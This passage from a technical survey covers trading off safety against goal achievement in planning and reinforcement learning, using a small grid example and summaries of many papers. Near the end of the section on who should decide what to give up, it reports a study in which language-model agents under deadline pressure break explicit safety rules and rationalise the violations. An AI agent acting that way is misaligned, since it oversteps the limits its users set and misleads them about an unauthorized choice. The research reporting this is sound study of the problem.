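A designer who ranks safety first doesn't have to decide how many successes would make up for one visit to the hazard, or know what level of safety is possible. On the original grid, no plan meets a required safety probability of 0.95, but a ranking still gives the robot the safest plan available. The robot also never accepts a lower safety probability in exchange for a higher goal probability, however large the gain.

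The drawback is that a planner that ranks safety first will also accept any loss in goal probability for a tiny gain in safety. Suppose s0 had an extra action with a safety probability of 0.9001 and a goal probability of 0. The planner would choose it over the south policy, which has a safety probability of 0.9 and a goal probability of 0.15. In a fleet of 10,000 robots, on average, one more robot would avoid the hazard, but none would reach the goal, compared with 1,500 under the south policy.

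A weighted sum would give the same choice only if the weight on safety were above 0.15/0.0001 = 1,500. So a ranking implies an exchange rate, which rises without limit as the difference in safety shrinks. A rate of 1,500 to one may be acceptable if the hazard is a person's death and the goal is a parcel delivery, but it is hard to defend if the hazard is a scratch on the robot.

A "stay" action has the same effect as the extra action, which may look contrived. If safety comes first, a robot that can stay in s0 with certainty never leaves, even if going south would enter the hazard only once in a million attempts. Roche and colleagues likewise complain that planners that rank the probability of success first often reject efficient policies for negligible gains.

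### Adding a tolerance

One remedy is to accept any policy whose safety probability is within a small tolerance of the best. With a tolerance of 0.001, the planner in the example would accept safety probabilities as low as 0.8991, so it could choose the south policy again.

Allowing a tolerance turns the ranking into a limit that depends on the best achievable value, and the designer still has to choose a number. Maximizing the goal probability can also use up the tolerance. If the planner can randomize between policies, it mixes in the east policy until the safety probability is exactly 0.8991, which raises the goal probability from 0.15 to 0.1504.

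Deleting actions no longer works either, because whether the robot can take a risky action depends on the risks it takes elsewhere. If the planner kept every action that loses at most 0.001 of safety, the losses could add up to about 0.1 over 100 steps.

A tolerance can also make choices inconsistent. Suppose that a robot must pick one of three actions outright and that the tolerance is again 0.001:

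| Action | Safety | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9000 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.9006 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.9012 | 0.1 |

If the planner compares two actions at a time, A beats B and B beats C because each difference in safety is within the tolerance. But C beats A because the difference between them, 0.0012, exceeds the tolerance. The planner can avoid this circle by comparing every action with the safest one, C, in which case it rejects A and chooses B. However, its choice between A and B then depends on whether C is available, even though it doesn't choose C. Without C, B would be the safest action, A would be within the tolerance, and the planner would choose A.

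Roche and colleagues replace the strict ranking with a fixed threshold for the probability of success and minimize the average cost of successful runs. In their experiments, varying the threshold produced policies across the whole trade-off between success and cost, while the strict ranking always returned the most cautious policy.

The drawback is a more complicated policy. A success that has already cost more than the average raises the average, so the best action can depend on the cost so far. In one of their examples, a slow action costs 5 and reaches the goal with probability 0.1, and otherwise changes nothing. A quick action costs 1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.6, but otherwise leads to a dead end. If the required probability of success is 0.64, an agent can try the slow action once and, if it fails, switch to the quick one. Its successful runs then cost 5.84 on average,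 compared with 6.13 for an agent that has no memory and chooses between the two actions at random before each attempt.

If costs are whole numbers and the total budget is fixed, a random choice between at most two deterministic policies is provably enough. However, these policies must track the cost so far, so with a budget of 1,000, the planner may need 1,001 copies of each state.

Expected utility theory offers another way to soften the ranking. Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, give each run a utility that falls as its cost rises, plus a bonus K if it reaches the goal. If K is larger than the range of the cost utility, any successful run is better than any failed one. But a policy with a lower goal probability can still have a higher expected utility if its cost is low enough. If the cost utility ranges from 0 to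 1 and K is 19, the planner chooses the lower-cost policy only if its goal probability is more than 19/20 (95%) of the other policy's.

Here, too, the best action generally depends on the cost so far. Freire and colleagues prove that if the cost utility falls exponentially, the best action stops depending on the cost so far once that cost passes some finite value. Further cost then hardly changes the utility, and the best policy is the one chosen by a strict ranking with goal probability first.

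## What can a planner do when its requirements cannot all be met?

Suppose a designer requires a safety probability of at least 0.95 and a goal probability of at least 0.15 on the 3×2 grid. No policy has a safety probability above 0.9, so none can meet both thresholds. The planner can refuse to return a policy, lower a threshold, change the task, or meet as many requirements as possible.

| Response | Resulting (safety, goal) |
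|---|---|
| Refuse | no policy |
| Lower the safety threshold to 0.9 | (0.9, 0.15) |
| Start the robot in s4 instead of s0 | (1, 1) |
| Accept the traps s2 and s3 as goals too | (0.9, 1) |
| Drop the safety requirement | anything from (0.9, 0.15) to (0, 0.5) |

Refusing the task works if the robot can wait somewhere safe, but not if it is already in s0, where both actions may lead into the hazard. For the same reason, making the goal easier leaves the safety probability at 0.9.

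The last row shows a problem with counting requirements. The south and east policies both meet the goal threshold and miss the safety threshold, so a planner that only counts ranks them equally, even though one misses by 0.05 and the other by 0.95. The planner also needs to measure how far each policy falls short.

### Carrying the dishes through the bedroom

Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska (2016), in *Specification Revision for Markov Decision Processes with Optimal Trade-off*, let the user put prices on changes to the task. In their example, a robot in the common room has to take a tray of dishes to the kitchen without breaking them or entering the bedroom:

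(¬break ∧ ¬bedroom) U (¬break ∧ kitchen).

An object partly blocks the direct route. The robot gets past it with probability 0.6 and otherwise breaks the dishes. It would always succeed by going through the bedroom, but the formula forbids that, so the highest probability of success is 0.6.

The user sets a penalty for counting one label as another. In one example, counting the bedroom as the common room has a penalty of 1, and counting the common room or the bedroom as the kitchen has a penalty of 10. All other substitutions have penalties too high for them to be used. A run's distance to satisfaction is the lowest total penalty of substitutions that make its sequence of labels satisfy the formula. A run in which the robot goes through the bedroom to the kitchen has a distance of 1, while a run in which it stays in the common room has a distance of 10.

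The algorithm builds these substitutions into the product of the MDP and the formula's automaton. It makes a copy of each action for every permitted way of relabeling the states the action may lead to. One copy of the move into the bedroom costs 1 and counts as staying in the common room, while another costs 10 and counts as reaching the kitchen. A run earns a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts it.

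The expected reward is then the probability of satisfying the revised formula, and the expected cost is the average distance to satisfaction. Value iteration computes the Pareto curve for these two objectives. The user picks a point on the curve, and a linear program produces the policy. The number of copies can grow exponentially with the number of permitted substitutions.

For the dishes, the curve extends from a success probability of 0.6 at no cost to a probability of 1 at a cost of 1. Going through the bedroom in half of all runs gives a probability of 0.8 at an expected cost of 0.5.

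We can apply the method to the 3×2 grid with the formula ¬hazard U goal1 and a penalty of 1 for treating the hazard s1 as ordinary ground. Without this revision, the highest probability of satisfying the formula is 0.1. With it, the south and east policies succeed with their usual probabilities of reaching the goal, and each policy's expected penalty is its probability of entering the hazard. The curve between them is therefore the familiar trade-off between safety and reaching the goal.

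#### What the revised probability leaves out

Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska also simulated a robot in a four-room building divided into a 10×10 grid. In one task, the robot has to reach region p5 without hitting an obstacle or passing through region p2. The user accepts p4 instead of p5 at a penalty of 1, p1 at a penalty of 5, and p3 at a penalty of 10. The last column of the table follows from these penalties.

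| Expected cost | Probability of satisfying the revised task | Probability of reaching p5 itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.63 | 0.67 | about 0.04 |
| 4.4 | 0.88 | about 0 |
| 9.8 | 0.98 | about 0 |

In the second row, the robot substitutes only p4, which costs 1, so it ends at p4 in about 63% of runs and at p5 in about 4%. The revision raises the reported probability of success by 0.15, but the robot almost stops doing what the user originally asked for. A user who sees only the first two columns could easily miss this.

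In another task, the robot has to visit three regions in order, and the user sets penalties of 1, 2 and 3 for skipping them. Without revision, the success probability is 0.36. If the robot skips the region that is hardest to reach, the probability rises to 0.88, with an expected penalty of 1.9. It reaches 1 when the robot never leaves its starting position, with a reported penalty of 5.7, although the three penalties add up to 6.

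Building each product took at most 21 seconds, and computing each curve or policy took less than 2 seconds. The success rates in 1,000 simulated runs were within 2% of the predicted values.

### Finishing as much of the task as possible

Assigning a penalty to every substitution takes effort. In *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, Lacerda, Parker and Hawes (2015) instead measure partial success from the formula's automaton. In their example, a robot has to check offices, some of which may be locked. One locked door makes the full task impossible, but the robot should still check the other rooms.

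Their planner ranks three objectives. It maximizes the probability of finishing the task, then the expected progress towards completion, and then minimizes the expected time. Maximizing progress alone could favor a policy that often comes close but never finishes.

To measure progress, the planner gives each automaton state q a distance d(q) from completion. The distance is 0 if the automaton accepts in q. If it can still reach an accepting state from q,

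d(q) = min over next states q′ of d(q′) + 1/n(q, q′),

where n(q, q′) is the number of label combinations that take the automaton from q to q′. The idea is that a step is easier if more combinations trigger it. If no accepting state is reachable, d(q) is the total number of states. A step's progress is the amount by which it reduces the distance, provided that the automaton cannot return to the earlier state. Steps that increase the distance count as 0.

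For example, the formula (¬a U b) ∧ (¬a U c) requires the robot to visit b and c, and to avoid a until it has visited both. At the start, two of the eight combinations of the labels a, b and c include both b and c and so complete the task at once, which makes the distance 1/2. Once the robot has visited b, the four combinations that include c complete the task, so the distance falls to 1/4. Visiting b therefore counts as progress of 1/4, and visiting c afterwards adds another 1/4.

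The initial distance of 1/2 relies on the robot visiting b and c at once, which is impossible if they are separate rooms, because the measure is calculated from the formula without considering the building. Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska object that such measures suit tasks that consist of visiting several places but can produce undesirable behavior in other tasks. A task with a single goal, such as goal1, has no intermediate step to reward, so the measure can't distinguish between failed runs.

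Lacerda and colleagues tested the planner on a model of an office floor with six rooms. The robot has to visit three of them and avoid a node representing a spot such as a fire exit. Each door is open with probability 0.9. One direct move ends at the forbidden node with probability 0.2, so the policy takes a detour. When the robot finds a closed door, it goes to the nearest unvisited room.

The probability of completing the task is 0.729, the probability that all three doors are open. The expected time is 11.8 minutes overall, 13.8 for successful runs and 6.4 for failed runs. Failed runs are shorter because the robot skips the locked rooms. These values come from the model, not from trials with a physical robot. Computing the policy took about nine minutes, nearly all of it for the second and third objectives. Lacerda and colleagues call this slower than desirable for such a small model.

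### The largest sets of requirements that can be guaranteed

Two papers from 2026 study how many of several competing requirements an agent can guarantee. In their models, an adversarial environment, rather than chance, chooses what happens after each action, and a guarantee must hold whatever it chooses. If an adversary chose the outcome of every move on the grid, a robot that has to leave s0 could guarantee neither safety nor reaching goal1. The south policy, which is safe with probability 0.9, would not guarantee safety because the robot could slip into the hazard.

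Weinhuber, Schnitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Property Synthesis*, compute all maximal sets of goals that an agent can guarantee together. A set is maximal if adding any other goal would make the guarantee impossible. In their example, an agent has three goals and two actions. After the first action, the environment chooses between a state that satisfies all three goals and one that satisfies only goals 1 and 2. The second action always leads to a state that satisfies goals 2 and 3. The agent can therefore guarantee {1, 2} or {2, 3}, but not all three.

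The algorithm works backwards from states where goals hold. It adds a set of goals to an earlier state if some action leads only to states from which the agent can guarantee that set. An agent that can guarantee a set can also guarantee all its subsets, so a short logical formula can represent many sets. In the example, the formula is "not goal 1 or not goal 3".

This was up to two orders of magnitude faster than checking the sets separately. On a robot navigation problem with 17 goals and about 100 million states, it took 1,003 seconds instead of 2,813. Weinhuber and colleagues compare their maximal sets to a Pareto curve made of separate points instead of a continuous line. They leave an extension to MDPs for future work.

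#### Promising in advance or adapting later

An agent may achieve more if it doesn't have to commit to particular goals in advance. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should visit five rooms of equal value. One path always leads to room 1. The other lets the robot visit two rooms, either 2 and 3 or 4 and 5, depending on how the environment sets a switch along the way.

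If only promises made at the start count, the robot should go to room 1, because it can't promise any particular room on the other path. If the number of rooms it visits counts, it should take the other path, where it is sure to visit two. Someone waiting in room 1 needs the promise, but an inspector who wants to cover as much of the building as possible doesn't.

The robot can also improve its plan along the way. Suppose it has reached room 2 and can either continue to room 3 or take a route that now guarantees rooms 4 and 5. Both choices preserve the original guarantee of two rooms, but the second raises the guarantee to three. A strategy that maximizes only the initial guarantee may continue to room 3, so Cao and colleagues also compute strategies that maximize the guaranteed total after every possible history.

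The methods were tested on 1,145 specifications that an agent cannot guarantee in full. Each method solved between 1,005 and 1,060 of them within five minutes per specification. Only 16 specifications had a higher guaranteed total when the method counted achieved goals than when it made promises in advance, so the extra flexibility of counting rarely mattered on these benchmarks.

The best choice could be different when the probabilities are known. A path that leads to all five rooms with probability 0.99 and to none otherwise guarantees nothing against an adversary, but its expected number of rooms is 4.95, far more than the guaranteed two.

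### Who should decide what to give up?

If the designer requires a safety probability of 0.95 and the planner returns the south policy with no warning, the robot takes twice the permitted risk without the designer's consent. The planner can instead report the conflict, propose the south policy and show how far that policy falls short of the requirement. The designer can then accept the risk, cancel the mission or start the robot somewhere else.

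The report should also identify which requirements conflict. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of sets for this in deterministic planning. A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals that cannot all be met, but dropping any one of them makes the others achievable together. A minimal correction set is a set of goals whose removal makes all the remaining goals achievable together, when removing only some of the set would not be enough.

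These definitions distinguish two kinds of failure in the grid. With a safety threshold of 0.95 and a goal threshold of 0.15, the safety threshold cannot be met even on its own, so dropping the goal would not help. With a safety threshold of 0.7 and a goal threshold of 0.25, each can be met on its own, but not both together. The designer could resolve this conflict by lowering either the safety threshold to 0.643 or the goal threshold to 0.228.

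#### Negotiating the risk of a dive

*Resolving Over-Constrained Probabilistic Temporal Problems through Chance Constraint Relaxation* (Yu, Fang and Williams, 2015) describes a planner that negotiates such changes with a person. In its example, a scientist wants an underwater robot to observe a volcanic eruption, expected at around 10:00 with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. The robot leaves at 8:00, needs at least 45 minutes to travel each way and 30 minutes to collect samples, and must arrive before the eruption. The scientist allows three hours for the mission and a 5% risk of failure, but no plan can meet both limits.

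The planner proposes a longer mission, and the scientist agrees to at most four hours. The robot must then leave the site by 11:15, so it can use only eruptions between 8:45 and 10:45. The probability of an eruption outside this period is 7.3%, and the planner proposes raising the risk limit to this value. The scientist refuses. The planner then proposes shortening the return journey by six minutes, which extends the period to 10:51 and lowers the risk to about 5%, and the scientist accepts.

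The algorithm finds conflicting constraints and searches for the resolution with the lowest total penalty, given a penalty for relaxing each time limit and the risk limit. When the user rejects a proposal, the algorithm adds the reason as a new constraint. Yu and colleagues argue that this exchange is necessary because users rarely state all their constraints at the start. If the planner had raised the risk limit on its own, the scientist would have taken a risk that a slightly faster return could have avoided.

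#### When a person can't easily choose

Choosing which goals to drop can still be hard after a planner reports the conflicts. Fouilhé and colleagues asked 131 people to plan a family's afternoon with 19 goals, which had 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. Each goal had a value that the planner did not have, and participants had 15 minutes to find the achievable set with the highest total. Only 19 of the 131 participants found it. Those who could ask a language model about conflicts scored 20.8 out of 27 on average, compared with 20.5 for those who chose from fixed questions, a difference that was not statistically significant.

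A planner can show users the alternatives to its choice. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) describes a planner that explains its policy by comparing it with other Pareto-optimal policies. In the paper's user study, these explanations made people better at judging whether the planner's choice was appropriate.

Sometimes the planner has no time to ask. Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, consider a self-driving car that has to make way for an ambulance, keep its distance from obstacles and never cross the center line. On a narrow street, it may be unable to do all three. A controller that must satisfy every rule finds no solution and stops the car, which then blocks the ambulance.

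Their controller decides by itself how far to relax rules, but it can relax only those that the designer has marked as negotiable. It finds the smallest total violation that makes a solution possible, then compares the consequences of different ways to distribute that violation among the rules. The total depends on how the designer scales the rules, because the car's distance from an obstacle and its distance across a line must be put in a common unit before they can be added.

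On the grid, the smallest total change to the thresholds (0.7, 0.25) lowers the goal threshold by 0.022. Lowering only the safety threshold would require a change of 0.057. But if the designer allows only the safety threshold to change, the planner has to make the larger change, which permits more danger.

A planner without such permission should report the conflict. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, test this with language-model agents. One task forbids flights but sets a deadline that the agent can meet only by flying. When no plan satisfies both the rule and the request, Jiang and Tang consider a justified refusal the correct response. They find that agents under this kind of pressure tend to sacrifice safety to complete the task, and that stronger reasoning makes this worse because the models produce justifications for breaking the rule. A user who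 reads such a justification may mistake an unauthorized violation for a necessary compromise.

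## Does the trade-off hold when the probabilities are wrong or must be learned?

Every figure for the grid so far assumes that the planner has the exact probabilities. Suppose instead that going south from s0 leads into the hazard with probability 0.2 rather than 0.1, and into the trap s3 with probability 0.7 rather than 0.8. The south policy is then safe with probability 0.8, although the planner still reports 0.9. Its probability of reaching the goal rises from 0.15 to 0.2, because a robot that enters the hazard goes on to reach goal1 half the time. The east policy is still safe with probability 0 and reaches the goal with probability 0.5, so safety and the goal conflict as before.

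The error does more harm when the policy is a compromise between safety and the goal. With a required safety probability of 0.7 and an assumed slip probability of 0.1, the planner sends 7/9 of runs south from s0. If the real slip probability is 0.2, the safety probability is 7/9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.62, below the requirement, and the goal probability is 0.267. This pair lies on the real Pareto curve, but not at the point the designer asked for.

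Other errors affect some policies but not others. If going east leads into the hazard with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6, the east policy still gives (0, 0.5), because the robot keeps trying until it leaves s0. The two ways of randomizing both give a safety probability of 0.7 in the model, but the error changes only one of them. A robot that draws once, before its first move, still goes south in 7/9 of its runs, so it is still safe with probability 0.7. A robot that draws at every visit to s0 now leaves s0 more often when it tries east, so it gets fewer chances to draw "south" afterwards and its safety probability drops to 0.63.

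A planner can choose an unsafe route if its model leaves out a hazard. *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) tested this on an 8×8 grid, where an agent had to reach the top right corner while avoiding unsafe squares. In the top row, wind pushed the agent down one square with probability 0.3. A planner whose model left out the wind sometimes took the route along the top and violated its safety limit, even with about a million search steps per decision. A second planner used the same windless model and only 512 steps, but discarded branches that a separately trained estimator rated as unsafe. It kept to the two right-hand columns and had no violations. The simulator used to train the estimator had the wrong wind probability, 0.25, but this was good enough because the safety limit was zero, so the planner only had to avoid squares where wind was possible.

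### Planning for a range of probabilities

A designer who doesn't know an exact probability may still know its range. Kwiatkowska and Parker let the probability of moving from s1 to s4 lie between 0.5 − Δ and 0.5 + Δ. They model this as a game in which a second player, the environment, picks the probability after the robot goes south from s1. The robot looks for the strategy that guarantees the highest probability of reaching the goal, whatever the environment picks.

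The environment's best choice is always 0.5 − Δ. The east policy always passes through s1, so it guarantees a goal probability of 0.5 − Δ. The south policy guarantees 0.1 + 0.1 × (0.5 − Δ) = 0.15 − 0.1Δ, since when it succeeds, it usually does so without visiting s1.

| Δ | East policy | South policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| 7/18 ≈ 0.389 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |

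The guaranteed value is the larger of the two, so the robot should switch from east to south when Δ exceeds 7/18. (The paper prints "min" in this formula. That must be a misprint, since for Δ = 0 it would give 0.15, when the east policy achieves 0.5.)

The number 7/18 is also the price on the hazard at which the south and east policies tie, and this is no coincidence. Lowering the chance of getting out of s1 by Δ costs a policy Δ for each run that enters the hazard. Its guaranteed goal probability is therefore

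goal − Δ · (1 − safety),

which is exactly its score when each visit to the hazard has a price of Δ. A robot that cares only about goal1 becomes careful around the hazard because it doesn't know how likely it is to get out again.

For larger models, value iteration needs one change: in each round, the planner computes each action's value using the worst probabilities that the ranges allow. To find these, it gives every next state its lowest permitted probability, then assigns the remainder to the next states, lowest-valued ones first, up to their upper limits. It then picks the action with the highest worst-case value.

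With two requirements, the worst case for one may be the best case for the other. Suppose the probability of slipping from s0 into s1 can be anything from 0.05 to 0.2, the probability of moving to s4 stays at 0.1, and s3 gets the rest. Under the south policy, the safety probability is lowest, at 0.8, when the slip probability is 0.2. The goal probability is lowest when the slip probability is 0.05, because the robot can still reach the goal from the hazard but not from s3. It is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125. The designer can promise (0.8, 0.125), even though no slip probability in the range produces this pair.

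### How many disturbances break a plan?

Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* that probabilities average over events and can hide how fragile a decision is, while planning against an opponent may rule out efficient routes that are rarely in danger. They instead count disturbances, events such as a gust of wind that override the agent's chosen action. A policy's breaking point is the smallest number of disturbances that makes it violate its requirement.

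The worst-case breaking point is the number of disturbances the environment must be able to use in a single run, and the expected breaking point is the average number over all runs. In one of the paper's examples, an agent must reach its goal with probability above 0.4. One disturbance per run isn't enough to prevent this, so the worst-case breaking point is 2. But the expected breaking point is only 1.1, because the environment always disturbs the agent in the first state and does so in another state only with probability 0.2.

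Suppose that on the 3×2 grid a wind can turn a move south from s0 into a move east, and that the required safety probability is 0.7. One gust lowers the south policy's safety probability from 0.9 to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the worst-case breaking point is 1. If the wind blows in only some runs, the safety probability falls to 0.7 when it blows in 10/27 ≈ 0.37 of them. The compromise policy is safe with probability exactly 0.7, so it has no margin and any such wind pushes it below the requirement. A designer who gives up all the excess safety for a higher goal probability also loses this resilience. The gust also raises the south policy's probability of reaching the goal from 0.15 to 0.36.

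If the wind has to keep blowing forever to hold a robot away from its goal, Grover and colleagues measure how often it must blow rather than how many times. For a given memoryless policy, they can compute the expected breaking point in polynomial time. Their algorithm for the worst case needs only polynomial memory but may take much more time. The policy with the highest worst-case breaking point may need to track how many disturbances could still come.

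### Estimating a risk by taking it

If nobody knows the probabilities, the robot can estimate them from experience. But to learn how often it slips into s1, it has to try going south, and one try in ten ends in the hazard.

A small number of tries can also be misleading. If the slip probability is 0.1, there is a 12% chance that a robot sees no slip in 20 tries. A planner that then assumes a slip probability of 0 treats south as completely safe, so for a required safety probability of 0.7 it sends 30% of runs east. A more careful planner can use an upper bound of 0.139, because any higher slip probability would give less than a 5% chance of 20 tries without a slip. The table shows the results of different assumptions when the real slip probability is 0.1.

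| Assumed slip | Share of runs that leave s0 by going south | Real safety | Real goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.63 | 0.255 |
| 0.1 | 0.778 | 0.70 | 0.228 |
| 0.139 | 0.813 | 0.73 | 0.215 |
| 0.2 | 0.875 | 0.79 | 0.194 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.150 |

All five pairs lie on the real Pareto curve. Underestimating the slip violates the safety limit, and overestimating it leads to fewer successes. If the assumed slip is above 0.3, the planner finds no policy that meets the limit, although one exists.

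The robot needs far more data to confirm that a hazard is rare. Showing with the same confidence that a risk is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 tries without an accident.

### Keeping to a limit while learning

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent without a model of its surroundings tries to maximize its reward while keeping the expected total of some undesirable quantity, such as hazard entries, below a limit. Many algorithms adjust a penalty on that quantity as they go, as described earlier for repeated missions on the grid. The agent can exceed the limit early on. If the penalty starts at 0 and rises by 0.07 after every mission with the east policy, the robot completes six such missions before the penalty passes 7/18, and it enters the hazard in all of them.

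Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many algorithms of this type are safe only once they have converged. That is acceptable for a robot that learns in a simulator, but one that learns among people could hurt someone before its algorithm converges.

To stay within the limit from the first run, the agent needs some prior knowledge. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent already has a policy that stays strictly below the limit and knows that policy's cost. The algorithm then estimates rewards optimistically, so that unfamiliar actions look worth trying, and costs pessimistically, so that the agent tries them only as often as the limit allows. With high probability, every policy it uses during learning stays within the limit. The gap from the best possible result shrinks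 in proportion to 1/√T after T runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

On the grid, suppose the robot knows that the south policy is safe with probability 0.9 and knows nothing about going east. If it assumes the worst, that going east is never safe (which happens to be true here), it can still use the east policy in 2/9 of its runs and keep the safety probability at 0.7. Those runs show it that east is the better route to goal1. With a required safety probability of 0.9, the robot could never try going east, because under its assumption any use of the east policy would bring the safety probability below 0.9. It therefore couldn't learn that east is the better route.

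Li and colleagues also weaken the assumption that the agent knows a safe policy and its cost. If the agent knows the policy but not the cost, it can estimate the cost conservatively and stay within the limit. If it doesn't know any safe policy, it has to find one first. Some violation is then unavoidable, but the total excess over the limit stays below a constant, however long the agent learns.

Pessimistic bounds can be so cautious that the agent learns slowly. Vignola and colleagues therefore draw several models consistent with the data and look for a policy that meets the limit in all of them. On the grid, if the models had slips of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the planner would have to meet the limit at 0.2 and send 7/8 of runs south. As data accumulates, the sampled models become more alike, and the planner can take more risk. Their algorithm also requires each policy to visit situations where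 the models still differ, so that the agent doesn't just repeat familiar behaviour.

The method approximates planning against the worst possible model, and it depends on at least one sampled model being close to the real one. If every sampled slip probability were 0.1 or lower when the real one is 0.2, the robot would be safe with a probability of only about 0.62. Vignola and colleagues prove how many samples make a close match likely. That number can be large, but they find far fewer are enough in practice. The method also needs a starting policy that meets the limit with some margin in every model the agent initially considers possible.

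### What exact compliance costs

How much data an agent needs depends on whether its final policy may exceed the limit slightly. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, give a bound for each case in terms of five quantities:

- S is the number of states.
- A is the number of actions.
- H is the number of moves in an episode, which is a run of fixed length.
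- ε is how far the final policy's expected reward may fall below the best possible within the limit.
- ζ is the slack, the difference between the limit and the expected cost of the safest policy.

The reward and the cost of each move lie between 0 and 1. If the policy may also exceed the cost limit by up to ε, then, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the agent needs

SAH³/ε² episodes.

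No algorithm can do better than this even without a safety limit, so a limit that the agent may exceed slightly costs almost nothing extra. If the final policy has to comply exactly, the number is

SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²).

Halving the slack therefore quadruples the bound. Requiring exact compliance multiplies the bound by H²/ζ². If runs on the grid last ten moves and the robot is allowed to enter the hazard with probability up to 0.3, the slack is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and the factor is 2,500. With a limit of 0.2, the slack is 0.1 and the factor is 10,000. With a limit of 0.1, which only just allows the south policy, the slack is 0 and the bound is infinite. These factors compare two formulas without their constants, so they don't predict how long a particular robot would have to train.

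The slack matters because the algorithm has to aim below the limit. It only has estimates of the real costs, so to ensure that it complies, it tightens the limit by a margin of ζε/(2H) and needs estimates about as precise as that margin. Replacing ε in the first formula with ζε/H gives SAH³ · H²/(ζ²ε²), which is the second formula.

The margin has to be this small because tightening the limit can reduce the reward. With a slack of 0.2, the planner can lower the hazard probability from 0.3 to 0.29 by using the safest policy in 5% of runs. With a slack of 0.02, lowering it from 0.12 to 0.11 requires the safest policy in half the runs. In the worst case, every run that uses the safest policy loses the full reward. The loss is smaller on the grid, where the curve is straight and both reductions lower the reward by about 0.004.

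Exact compliance is also difficult for an agent that can test any action in any state. Liu and colleagues show that their bound matches a known lower bound for that easier setting, so learning from complete runs is no harder, up to logarithmic factors.

Their guarantee applies to the final policy, which is a mixture of all the policies used during training. While learning, the agent may exceed the limit in some episodes and stay well below it in others. A designer who needs every training run to respect the limit has to use a method like that of Li and colleagues and supply a safe policy at the start.

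### Shields

A shield, or safety filter, checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks or changes it if the risk is too high. The part of the system that pursues the goal can then ignore safety. But limiting the risk of each action is different from limiting the risk of a whole run. The table shows how a shield affects a robot on the grid that pursues only goal1.

| Highest risk allowed per move | Moves allowed in s0 | Resulting (safety, goal) |
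|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | none | undefined |
| from 0.1 to just below 0.6 | south | (0.9, 0.15) |
| 0.6 or more | south and east | (0, 0.5) |

No shield setting gives (0.7, 0.228). A strict shield blocks the best route to the goal, and a lenient one lets the robot keep trying east until it enters the hazard. If the robot could also stay in s0 with certainty, the first row would become (1, 0).

A shield's protection also depends on the accuracy of its probability estimates. Suppose a shield allows a risk of up to 0.15 per move. If the estimated slip probability is 0.1 but the true value is 0.2, the shield allows a move it should block. With the correct estimate, it blocks both moves in s0, leaving the robot with no permitted move.

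Zhang and colleagues discuss this last case, in which a filter that requires a safe action cannot return one. Their filter limits the harm instead, as with the falling humanoid robot. They also note the subtler problem that filters usually replace a blocked action with the most similar permitted one, which may be a poor choice for the task. For example, a robot that heads straight for a doorway with a person in it might keep stopping just short of the person, even though it could reach its goal through another door.

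To address this, they train the part that pursues the goal with the filter already in place, so it learns which plans the filter will allow. With a perfect filter, this produces the best safe policy. But a learned filter is imperfect, and its estimate of future harm doesn't prove that a plan is safe.

The alternative is to combine safety and the task in one objective, but then it is again difficult to choose how much weight to give safety. Zhang and colleagues add that adjusting this weight during training can cause instability.

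### Learned policies on a 5×5 grid

*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) measures both probabilities for learned policies on a 5×5 grid. The start is in the middle of the left edge and the goal is in the middle of the right edge. Three hazard cells form a wall between them, with a gap at each end. The shortest safe route takes eight moves.

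In every cell, the agent's regular controller picks a direction and its emergency controller picks one of two modes. In "Normal" mode, the agent moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and otherwise goes elsewhere or stays put. In "Shield" mode, that probability drops to 0.6, but the agent stays where it is if a move would lead into a hazard.

The emergency controller learns to maximize the agent's long-term chance of survival, even if the regular controller makes the worst possible choices. The regular controller learns more slowly and minimizes the number of moves to the goal, given that the agent stays safe. Lin and colleagues compare this method with RCRL, which adjusts a penalty on safety violations, and RESPO, which estimates the probability of a future violation and weighs it against the reward. They trained each method for 150,000 moves with each of the same 100 random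 seeds. They then calculated the probability that the final policy reaches the goal within 60 moves, and the probability that it enters a hazard within the same limit.

The new method had a violation probability of zero and a substantial probability of reaching the goal. RCRL and RESPO were both less likely to reach the goal and had a high violation probability. The methods ranked the same in a second test, where a simulated car trained for 300,000 moves had to get past a barrier of eight hazards.

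These results are weak evidence about the trade-off, because safety and the goal barely conflict on this grid. An agent that always uses Shield mode can't enter a hazard. It advances by roughly half a cell per move on average, so it needs about 15 moves for the route around the wall and will almost always arrive within 60. Without Shield mode, an agent that keeps trying to get past the wall enters a hazard with probability of at least 0.125, because in either gap it is only seven times as likely to move on as to slip sideways into the wall. Entering a hazard also ends the run, so it can never be a shortcut. RCRL and RESPO could use Shield mode too, so their policies were worse than necessary at both avoiding hazards and reaching the goal. The experiment therefore shows a difference in how well the methods learn, not that safety makes the goal harder to reach. The comparison is also slightly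 uneven, because RCRL and RESPO give less weight to later moves and the new method does not.

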